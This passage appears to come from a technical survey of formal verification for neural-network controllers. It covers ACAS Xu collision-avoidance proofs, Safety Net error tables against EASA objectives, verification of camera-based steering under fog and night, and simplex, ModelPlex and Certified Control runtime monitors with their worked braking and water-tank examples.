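4. Repeat from the boxes that are left, until there are none or until one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the encounter begins.

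The rounded system is safe if every piece runs out of predecessors, but it allows a collision if the search reaches the start of an encounter. In that case, Bak and Tran replayed a starting state from the encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they halved the grid steps and tried again.

Researchers usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks allowed collisions too. In one case, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get away. A longer range might have prevented the collision.

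In a more worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind, and the own aircraft, at 114 feet per second, is already moving out of its path. After several seconds of "clear of conflict", the system advises a right turn and keeps turning the aircraft until the two are 254 feet apart. Calculations from the starting positions that Bak and Tran published show that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight, so the safety system caused the collision.

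Both intruders exceed the ACAS Xu standard's maximum speed of 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so they may be unrealistically fast. But Bak and Tran also found a collision well within that limit, with the intruder at 390 feet per second and the own aircraft at 111. When the intruder's direction passes through the point directly behind the own aircraft, its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The aircraft collide seconds later. The jump is probably the cause, since it means two nearly identical situations give the network very different inputs.

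The favourable assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make these collisions stronger evidence against the networks, because neither sensor noise nor slow pilot responses could have caused them.

### What random simulation finds

Developers had earlier tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. The collision probability was about 10⁻⁴, but the simulations could not show whether the noise or the system itself caused the collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under ideal assumptions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained on average 17.07 unsafe runs. With a difference in vertical speed, the average was 0.07. They ran a hundred batches, so that is about seven collisions in 150 million runs, and at least 93 batches must have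 contained none.

Random runs also missed the more surprising cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, the random runs found collisions only with intruders faster than 927 feet per second, while the search found one with an intruder flying at 390. In encounters with a vertical speed difference, the search found a collision with the own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest own aircraft to collide in the random runs flew at 343.

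These frequencies are not accident rates, because real traffic is not evenly distributed over all speeds and angles. They are still relevant to how developers evaluate such systems, which is usually by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do very well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

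### A proof about a different controller

After their attempt at a full proof failed, Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft, so they restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. They then proved the rounded system safe in this range, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement led to a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. In that collision, the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit.

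The proof at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second does not show that the original networks are safe at those speeds. The original controller gives the network the exact state, while the rounded controller gives it the representative state of the box containing that state. The two advisories match wherever the network gives the same advisory throughout a box. But suppose the network advises a right turn in most of a box and "clear of conflict" in a thin strip along one edge. The rounded controller turns right everywhere in that box, while the original controller flies straight when it enters the strip. A second later, the original controller's aircraft is in a different position than it would be under the rounded controller, and the proof does not cover what happens from there.

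Bak and Tran prove that repeatedly refining the grid eventually yields either a safe rounded system or a collision in the original one. A collision shows that the original networks are unsafe, because the method replays it without rounding, but a proof of safety only shows that a slightly different controller is safe.

A simple remedy is to add the rounding step to the aircraft's software. The aircraft then runs the same program that the proof covers, though performance is usually slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

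Two limits would remain. The speed range covered by the proof barely overlaps the standard's, which ends at about 1,013 feet per second. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could in principle pass through it between checks. Known methods can catch such collisions by enlarging the sets of states, but the published proof does not use them.

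### Safety Nets: checking every point of the grid

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center check whether the networks reproduce the original table, rather than whether they avoid collisions, and then correct every mistake. They train the networks on the whole table, run them at every grid point, and store each point where the network is wrong in a smaller error table, together with the right advisory. During operation, the combined system, which they call a Safety Net, looks in the error table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

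Safety Nets were built for HorizontalCAS, which has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and VerticalCAS, which has nine networks with about 4.05 million each.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

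With the error table in place, the advisory is correct at every grid point, in the sense that it matches the original lookup table. A less accurate network only makes the error table larger. This is attractive for a safety case because nobody has to argue about what the network has learned.

The savings are less impressive than they look because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, and HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller systems. A plain table storing the best advisory in one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, and would give exactly the same answers. More compact storage could reduce the VerticalCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. The method's value depends on how well it works on the real system's much larger tables, and nobody yet knows what share of those the networks would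 get right.

### The EASA objectives

In Europe, an applicant would seek certification for such a system from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists objectives that a developer should meet. Christensen and colleagues name eleven that Safety Nets fulfil or partly address, and they consider three especially important. Under LM-04, the developer should provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning the difference between errors measured in development and errors in operation. Under LM-10 and IMP-11, the developer should verify the trained model, and later the version that runs on the aircraft, against its requirements.

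The claim about LM-04 is strong because it doesn't depend on statistical bounds, which EASA acknowledges are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. A Safety Net rounds every input to the nearest grid point, and its developers have checked every grid point, so the network never receives an untested input. The difference, measured against the table, is zero. LM-10 and IMP-11 follow in the same way if the table is the requirement.

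Other entries on the list are more doubtful. LM-12 requires stability, which EASA describes in terms of input fluctuations such as sensor noise. Christensen and colleagues treat stability as a by-product of checking every point, but the correct answers at two neighbouring points can differ, and a small sensor error can switch the system from one to the other. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of 5% in HorizontalCAS, many cells permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn.

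LM-13 calls for robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the intended range. A Safety Net can detect these with a simple range check, but another part of the aircraft, such as a fallback controller, has to handle them. EASA also wants the test data for safety-related applications to share no points with the training data, whereas Safety Nets use the same points for both. This departure seems reasonable because the points make up the entire grid, so the network doesn't need to generalise beyond them, but a regulator would still have to agree.

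The developers did the mapping to the objectives themselves, and the objectives may change. EASA (2026) has put a new version of the concept paper out for consultation, with comments due by August 12, 2026. The new version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. According to Christensen and colleagues, their three main objectives carry over, though LM-04 is now split into a bound given in advance and a check afterwards. Safety Nets satisfy the check, but the advance bound remains a problem for large networks.

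### Between the grid points

The guarantee holds at the grid points, but real aircraft are almost always between them. The HorizontalCAS grid lists angles in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points. A Safety Net can't do this because its error table stores only the best advisory. Between grid points, it therefore behaves differently from the system it replaces.

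In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced an earlier version of the idea that certified whole boxes. They used the table's grid values as the edges of the boxes and ran a verifier on each box to check that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. Boxes that failed went into the error table. The guarantee therefore covers all the continuous states within a box, and the system needs no rounding.

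Checking a box is much harder than checking a point because it requires a proof rather than a single run of the network. Damour and colleagues covered 304,000 boxes, all for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation and for a single pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. Their networks took up 122 to 218 MB, far more than the newer ones, although the error tables needed less than 0.2 MB. Christensen and colleagues cover all the time values and both systems, but only at points, and leave continuous regions to future work.

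### Fixed speeds and the table's own model

Much of the real operating range lies outside the grid altogether. Christensen and colleagues set out the differences between HorizontalCAS and the ACAS Xu standard:

| | HorizontalCAS | ACAS Xu standard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | up to 56,000 ft | up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Speed of the own aircraft | 200 ft/s only | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
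| Speed of the intruder | 200 ft/s only | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
| Climbs and descents | none | combined with turns |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | about 1.2 billion |

The results are presented as a demonstration of the method, not a certification of ACAS Xu. The fixed speeds are a particular problem because, with both aircraft at 200 feet per second, the Safety Net operates in the equal-speed case for which Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove that HorizontalCAS avoids collisions. Their successful proof used speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and covered different networks, so it does not apply to the Safety Net.

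The system also assumes a single intruder. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X uses the scores of all the advisories to choose an action. The networks in the final Safety Nets learn only which advisory is best, so those scores are not available to combine.

Even a perfect copy of the table would inherit its assumptions. The optimisation behind HorizontalCAS assumes that an intruder turns at no more than one degree per second, and it uses a simple distribution that gives the average turn rate a probability of one half and each extreme one quarter. It also weighs the risk of a collision against a penalty for alerting, so the best-scoring advisory can leave some risk of collision.

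*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, by Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), presents an assurance case for the earlier system that certifies boxes. According to Christensen and colleagues, its central argument is that the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with the table amounts to complete verification. This is valid for the step from specification to implementation, but the safety case must still show that following the table keeps aircraft apart.

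A Safety Net might well prevent the collision Bak and Tran found that seems to come from the jump in the angle, if the table gives better advice there. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes many of their own networks' errors. A Safety Net probably wouldn't prevent the collision in which a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, because no better advice was available within that range.

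The two approaches could be combined, because Bak and Tran's backward search can handle a Safety Net that rounds its inputs. The search would test the advice itself, whether it comes from the network or the error table. The result would still assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Estimating how often real encounters violate those assumptions requires flight records and long failure-free operation.

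## Camera-based steering: choosing which images the proof covers

Developers can state the verified domain of a collision avoidance network as ranges of distance, angle and speed, because its inputs are a few such numbers. A network that steers a car from a camera takes thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations of them are pictures of a road. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", a set that depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else in view. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does compute such sets for very simple scenes, in simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, by transforming each object in the picture separately.

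The pixel balls used for image classifiers suit this problem poorly, because a ball around a daytime image that is large enough to contain the same road at night also contains vast numbers of images that no camera could produce. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that if every pixel may take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

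A proof can fail even when it covers only a very small ball around an image. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a model car whose network was trained on 385 photographs of a Lego road. The network estimates where the centre of the track lies in an image 112 pixels wide. When the normalised pixel values could change by up to 0.001, the verifier could show only that the horizontal estimate lay between pixels 9 and 107. At 0.01, the range was the whole image. The network may be much steadier than these bounds suggest, but they are too loose to support a safety argument.

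### A single number for the strength of fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, chose a much smaller set. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same view under different conditions. At each camera position along a road, they captured one clear image and one image in fog, at night or in low sun, and then defined a family of blends:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

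At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the condition is at full strength. At each position, the verifier has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of unknown pixel values. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used bound propagation on each to find how far the steering could move.

They did this for a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. The networks are small (5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons) because the bounds take more computation for larger networks. The networks control only the steering, and the simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, holds a constant 20 mph.

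### From lane width to steering angle

The harm to avoid is leaving the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side.

To turn this distance into a steering limit, suppose the steering is off by a constant small angle Δδ. A car with speed v and wheelbase L then turns away from the lane direction at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is off by vΔδt/L, and it drifts sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives

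y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The tolerance is therefore 0.0120, which is this error as a fraction of the car's maximum steering angle.

T is how long an error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Physics does not determine T, so Ghalan and colleagues fitted it from the steering error at which highway laps began to fail, then reused that value on the arterial road.

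At each position, the verifier bounds how much the steering on a blended image can differ from the steering on the clear one. A network gets a certificate if the average difference over the whole road stays within the tolerance for every choice of blending strengths, even when the strength varies by position. Ghalan and colleagues first used the worst single image instead of the average, but that test rejected networks that drove well.

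### What the bounds found

The table shows the largest distance from the lane centre over three laps at full strength, followed by the verifier's result. It leaves out clear conditions, where the certificate is trivially true.

| Training | Condition | Highway | Arterial road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | 1.32 ft, certified | left the lane, refused |
| Clear only | Night | left the lane, refused | left the lane, refused |
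| Clear only | Low sun | left the lane, refused | left the lane, refused |
| All conditions | Fog | 0.37 ft, certified | 1.95 ft, refused |
| All conditions | Night | 0.85 ft, certified | 1.00 ft, refused |
| All conditions | Low sun | 0.54 ft, certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

The verifier's result matches the driving in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the verifier did not certify a network that stayed in its lane. However, the networks trained on all conditions had to drive safely in all of them before verification began, so their driving outcomes were already known. Only the six results for the networks trained on clear images were real predictions. All six were right, but three were for the road on which Ghalan and colleagues had fitted T.

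The arterial results for the network trained on all conditions are also odd. The network drove best at night, a condition the verifier did not certify, and used up the entire 2.19-foot margin in low sun, the condition it did certify.

For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, full-strength fog shifts the average steering by 0.69 of the tolerance, and full-strength low sun shifts it by 0.37. Both would pass a check of the captured conditions alone. But at intermediate strengths, the shift peaks at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60). Testing the extremes is not enough because the network's response does not grow steadily with the strength of the condition. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full strength.

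Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the network left its lane on every attempted lap in both conditions. I don't think the laps support this, because they were all driven at full strength, where the average shift was within the tolerance. The car never drove in fog at strength 0.41. Something else must have caused the departures, and the averaging may well have hidden it.

The arterial average covers 133 positions about 1.6 seconds apart, or roughly three and a half minutes of driving. A network could satisfy the specification while pulling steadily to the right on one stretch and to the left on another, because the two can cancel out in the average. Either pull could take the car out of its lane within two seconds. Another possible cause is that a drifting car's camera records the road from positions where nobody captured an image. Ghalan and colleagues plan to drive laps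 at intermediate strengths, which would show whether the peaks matter.

The two cautious mismatches are easier to explain. For the network trained on all conditions, the average on the arterial road stays within the tolerance at any single strength of fog or night. It exceeds the tolerance, by 18% and 21%, only if the strength changes from position to position in the least favourable way. Real fog comes in patches, so this case is reasonable to check, but the simulator applies one strength to the whole road.

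Running the network on 133 × 10 = 1,330 images would find the worst combination of ten strengths at each of 133 positions. Each term in the average depends only on the strength at its own position, so the largest average is the average of the largest values at each position. Ghalan and colleagues point out that trying every combination would take 10¹³³ tests, but this overstates the proof's advantage over testing. Beyond what the 1,330 images would show, the proof covers the strengths between the ten samples.

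The results also depend on T. The highway verdicts hold across a 1.7-fold range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. The arterial results are more sensitive to T, because the shift relative to the tolerance grows with T². Lowering T from 1.85 to 1.5 seconds shrinks every ratio of shift to tolerance by a third, so the peak in fog falls from 1.01 to 0.66 and the two excesses of 18% and 21% disappear. Lowering T to just 1.84 seconds is enough to bring the fog peak within the tolerance.

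### Does the blend cover real fog?

The coverage claim in a safety case would have to be that fog, night and low sun on these roads produce images in the family x(s). On the arterial road, that family is 133 line segments in a space of thousands of dimensions. A real image will almost never lie exactly on one of them, so the safety case depends on whether the network responds to real conditions as it does to the blends.

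There is reason to doubt that blending clear and foggy images reproduces light fog. By the standard law for fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 50% of the contrast at 20 metres, and so about 3% at 100 metres. Fog half as dense leaves 71% at 20 metres and 18% at 100. The blend at s = 0.5 averages the clear and foggy images, which leaves 75% at 20 metres but 52% at 100. Distant lane markings that light fog would nearly hide are still easy to see in the blend. Similarly, the simulator turns the headlights on at night, so a blend of day and night shows them at half brightness, unlike a real scene at dusk.

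Ghalan and colleagues first generated fog from the standard law, but abandoned this approach. The result matched the simulator's fog fairly well (R² = 0.848 on the road area), but the network reacted far more strongly to it, and formulas for night failed in the same way. Visual similarity therefore isn't enough to show that a network will respond to two kinds of image alike. This is good evidence for using rendered images instead of formulas, but it also raises doubt about the renders, since a network might respond differently to real fog than to the simulator's. This wasn't tested, because the study used no real camera.

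Ghalan and colleagues considered real photographs from the ACDC dataset, which pairs adverse-weather images with clear ones of the same places. But the pairs come from separate drives, so they also differ in viewpoint and traffic. The researchers left out rain because the simulator renders it with random movement, which a blend of two fixed images can't represent. They also excluded intersections. The certificates therefore don't cover wet roads or intersections, however narrow the bounds are.

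### Runway images from a generator

Another option is to let a second neural network define the set of images. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera. They trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view, and produces an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image.

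Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. This let Katz and colleagues use the same kind of closed-loop analysis as for collision avoidance, dividing position and heading into 16,384 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position, provided its heading is not too far off. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

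This specification is much closer to the harm than an average steering shift, but the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and the developers' choices directly affect which images those are. Katz and colleagues noticed that extreme values of the two extra numbers gave images with odd artefacts, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible, but it also shrank the verified domain. One of their generators produced only images of the runway between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have been mathematically valid but covered no image with a dash in it.

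To detect such gaps, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can make. This tests whether the generator covers its training data, but not whether those data cover the runway. All 10,000 training images came from one 200-metre stretch, with no variation in weather or time of day.

Tests of a related network suggest how much that omission could matter. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran Boeing's experimental TaxiNet through about 4,000 simulations with varied daylight, cloud, rain and starting points. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The causes included dim morning light, a crossing runway that hid the markings, and the aircraft's own shadow on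 clear afternoons. All the failing runs succeeded when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, so errors in those estimates had caused the failures. Retraining on varied images reduced runway departures to 0.6% in the best case, but the network still failed at the crossing.

Newer work has made the proofs tighter, but they still depend on the generator. Cai and colleagues analysed several control steps at once. The older method's final set of reachable states for the taxiing aircraft was 175% larger than theirs. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues dropped the extra numbers, so each physical state produces exactly one image. Their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower, but such a generator can't show the same position in both sunshine and shade. They also found, as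 Ghalan and colleagues did with their fog formula, that accurate images do not guarantee accurate control. In one task, training the generator to reproduce the controller's actions as well as the pixels cut the difference between the simulated and real paths from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. Geng, Li and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the system with the generator in it.

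*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids describing images by replacing the camera and the TaxiNet network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the true heading error was in the "zero" class, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. A program can use such a table to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The method works for networks of any size, but it assumes that the measured images are a random sample of the images the camera will capture in operation and that the mix never changes.

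A change in lighting alone can break that assumption. Watson, Alur and colleagues measured TaxiNet's heading accuracy as 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, 2025). They use a separate table for each lighting condition, which helps as long as someone has listed the conditions and collected images for each. Peper, Miao and colleagues collect fresh data from a new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges (*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, 2025). In practice, they summarise this probability by its median over all states, so the old model may fit badly in almost half of them.

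### Bounds on a late layer

Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that suggests the next point for a car to steer towards. They began the proof at a layer near the output, where the network has reduced the image to a modest number of values, rather than using pixels or a generator. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer, and in some cases the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges. While the car drives, a simple check raises a warning if any value falls outside them.

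This helps a safety case because the car can check whether each camera image belongs to the verified domain, which nobody can do when the domain is defined by blends or generated images. The share of images that trigger a warning directly measures how often the car leaves the domain. The training images came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany, so a different road might trigger many warnings.

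The requirement still has to refer to what is in the picture, such as a right-hand bend, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise bends from the same late-layer values. They could prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the classifier detects a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight in that case, which seems to me the more likely mistake.

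The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every image. If the classifier misses a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such an image γ and reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, provided the missed bends in the training data are safe. This figure can overstate how well the proof covers bends, because γ is a share of all images. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one in twenty of them, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof omits 5% of the bends.

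The classifier's errors are also unlikely to be independent of the steering network's, because both use the same late-layer values. If the earlier layers encode a bend in fog as a straight road, the network may steer straight while the classifier reports no bend. The check gives no warning if the resulting values are ordinary for a straight road. For other properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the network had discarded that information before the late layers.

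## Controllers with runtime monitors and a proved fallback

The check on the Audi network raises a warning when an image falls outside the verified domain. To keep the car on the road, a fallback must then take over, and it must be able to bring the car to safety from its current position. The standard design for this is the simplex architecture, which lets an unverified controller run a system for as long as a verified one could still take over safely. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

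### The simplex architecture

The design has four parts:

- The main controller does the everyday work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and usually performs less well.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which, according to a proof, the backup can always keep the system safe. Engineers compute it in advance.
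- The switch tests each action that the main controller proposes. If the action could take the system out of the recoverable set before the next test, the backup takes over.

Safety follows by induction. The system starts in the recoverable set, and at every test either the proposed action keeps it there or the backup takes over from a state inside the set. The argument holds whatever the main controller does, so the controller's size and training don't matter.

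The recoverable set is smaller than the set of safe states. A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a wall five metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup controller can prevent the crash.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example of the same idea. The 777's main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

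### The last safe moment to brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup simply brakes. It needs τ = 0.5 seconds to take effect and then slows the car by a = 8 metres per second squared. From speed v, the car stops within

vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

The recoverable set is every combination of speed and distance in which the obstacle is at least that far away.

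Switching at exactly 35 metres would be too late, because the switch only tests the state at intervals. If it tests ten times a second and the main controller can accelerate by 3 metres per second squared, the car may cover another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next test. From that speed it needs 35.9 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over when the obstacle is about 38 metres away. With only one test per second, the distance would be 66 metres. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats the interval as part of the design, with a separate backup for each interval.

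Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 60 metres to stop, but the backup still takes over 38 metres from the obstacle. After the half-second delay, 28 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 4 · 28) = 13.3 metres per second, or 48 km/h.

Every component worked as designed, and the theorem is still true, since it only covers cars that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The switch did not detect the problem because it measures distance and speed but not grip. Engineers could assume a wet road at all times, but the backup would then take over at 64 metres even in dry weather, 26 metres earlier than necessary.

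### A delivery robot with a one-metre limit

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a simplex controller on a real robot. The robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements, so it has to stay within one metre of its path. Its backups are two versions of a standard path-following method. Computing the recoverable set took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop, and the switch uses the part of the set that fits the current bend in the path.

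The researchers introduced faults into the main controller, which in simulation meant reversing its steering. They also varied how far ahead the switch predicts the robot's motion. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in any run. The last two columns are for circular tracks.

| Look-ahead | Simulation using the proof's equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
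|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not needed | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | not needed | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not needed | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With a look-ahead of one control step, 0.05 seconds, the robot stayed within its limit in 4,000 simulated runs in which it moved exactly as the proof assumes. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than eleven metres. A look-ahead of half a second kept the robot within the limit in the more realistic simulation and almost always did so on the hardware, where the robot broke the limit three times when using both backups in combination.

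At 0.75 seconds, the backup intervened 70 times without a violation, but that value came from experiments, not from the proof. Even if the 70 interventions were independent and typical of real use, they would show only that fewer than about 4% of interventions fail, with 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues propose replacing this tuning by including wheel slip and actuator delays in the proof.

A neural network trained on recordings of a human operator then drove the robot on an urban test track. Over three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the backup took over about once per run, for at most about a second. The look-ahead was 0.6 seconds, between a value that had failed on the circular tracks and one that had worked.

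The switch took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 at worst, out of 50 available. Other recent designs use more computing time to intervene less. Jäger and colleagues review two such designs from 2025. One extends the recoverable set during operation when a prediction falls outside it. The other verifies whole sequences of commands before executing them, and uses a stored safe sequence if verification doesn't finish in time.

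### ModelPlex: checking the model during operation

The wet road and the slipping wheels are cases where the model is wrong, and a plain simplex switch doesn't check whether the model matches reality. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a check from the safety proof.

The example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the net inflow and ε the longest time between control decisions. In the model, the controller may choose any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and the level changes at exactly the rate f. A theorem prover confirms that the level then stays between 0 and m.

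An obvious monitor would check whether the level is still below m, but when that check fails the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead asks whether the model can explain the change from one measurement to the next. The theorem prover turns this question into arithmetic that a small computer can evaluate:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old)/ε, x_new = x_old + f · t, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε,

where t is the time since the last decision and neither level is negative. In practice the equation for x_new needs some tolerance. Because the prover derives the conditions step by step, it also produces a proof that they are the right ones.

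Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a faulty controller, a maximum level of 1 and a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller requested too much inflow. A monitor that checks only the commands detected this before the valve moved, and the fallback drained the tank. At 12 seconds, an unmodelled extra inflow of 0.05 began. The command monitor could not detect this because the commands were fine, but the monitor for the whole model reported it at 14 seconds. The fallback again kept the tank from overflowing.

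This second detection came two seconds late, and the tank was safe only because the disturbance was small. If the level had been 0.9, the inflow of 0.05 that the model allows would have filled the tank exactly to 1 in two seconds. With the extra 0.05, the level would have reached 1.1, and the monitor would have reported the problem after the overflow.

ModelPlex therefore has another monitor that checks each command against every disturbance up to a stated size. For disturbances of up to 0.05, it would allow no net inflow when the water level is 0.9. The limit on disturbance size is a new premise, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without one. They derived this predictive monitor only for the water tank, though they also produced command monitors for models of cruise control, train control and a ground robot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) later turned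 verified models of this kind into executable controllers and monitors for ordinary robot hardware.

On the wet road, a model monitor would compare the expected loss of speed, 0.8 metres per second in each tenth of a second, with the 0.4 that the car actually achieves. It would detect the discrepancy as soon as the brakes take effect. By then the car is 28 metres from the obstacle and needs 50 to stop, so the detection comes too late for this obstacle, though it can help with later ones. Preventing the collision would require either measuring the grip earlier or allowing for poor grip in the proof from the start.

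### Certified Control: evidence for a small checker

A simplex switch relies on data about where the obstacle is. In a driverless car, that data usually comes from large neural networks, so the verified backup depends on unverified perception. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't simultaneously be simple enough to verify, prevent collisions reliably and raise few false alarms. For example, a simple monitor might brake when at least 10% of the points from a laser scanner are close to the car. It would miss a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10% of the points, but a lower threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes.

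In Certified Control, the main system does the hard perception work, then sends the checker a certificate to justify its proposed action. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings, so the main system can choose which ones to include but can't invent any.

To justify driving on, the main system selects laser points that cover the lane ahead. The beam reached each point without being blocked. The checker tests whether every point lies beyond the stopping distance, whether the points reach the edges of the lane, and whether the gaps between them are small enough. If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The main system can leave out points that hit snowflakes because enough points remain between them. If it wrongly leaves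 out the points that hit a real obstacle, the selection has a hole where the obstacle is.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the checker accepted the certificate and the car could continue. They then altered the main system so that it mistook thin obstacles (plastic cables representing fallen branches) for snow. The checker found gaps in the certificate and blocked the action. The checker has 32 lines of code, while the part of the main system that produces the certificate has 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that a slightly different version of the checker, not the one on the car, is correct.

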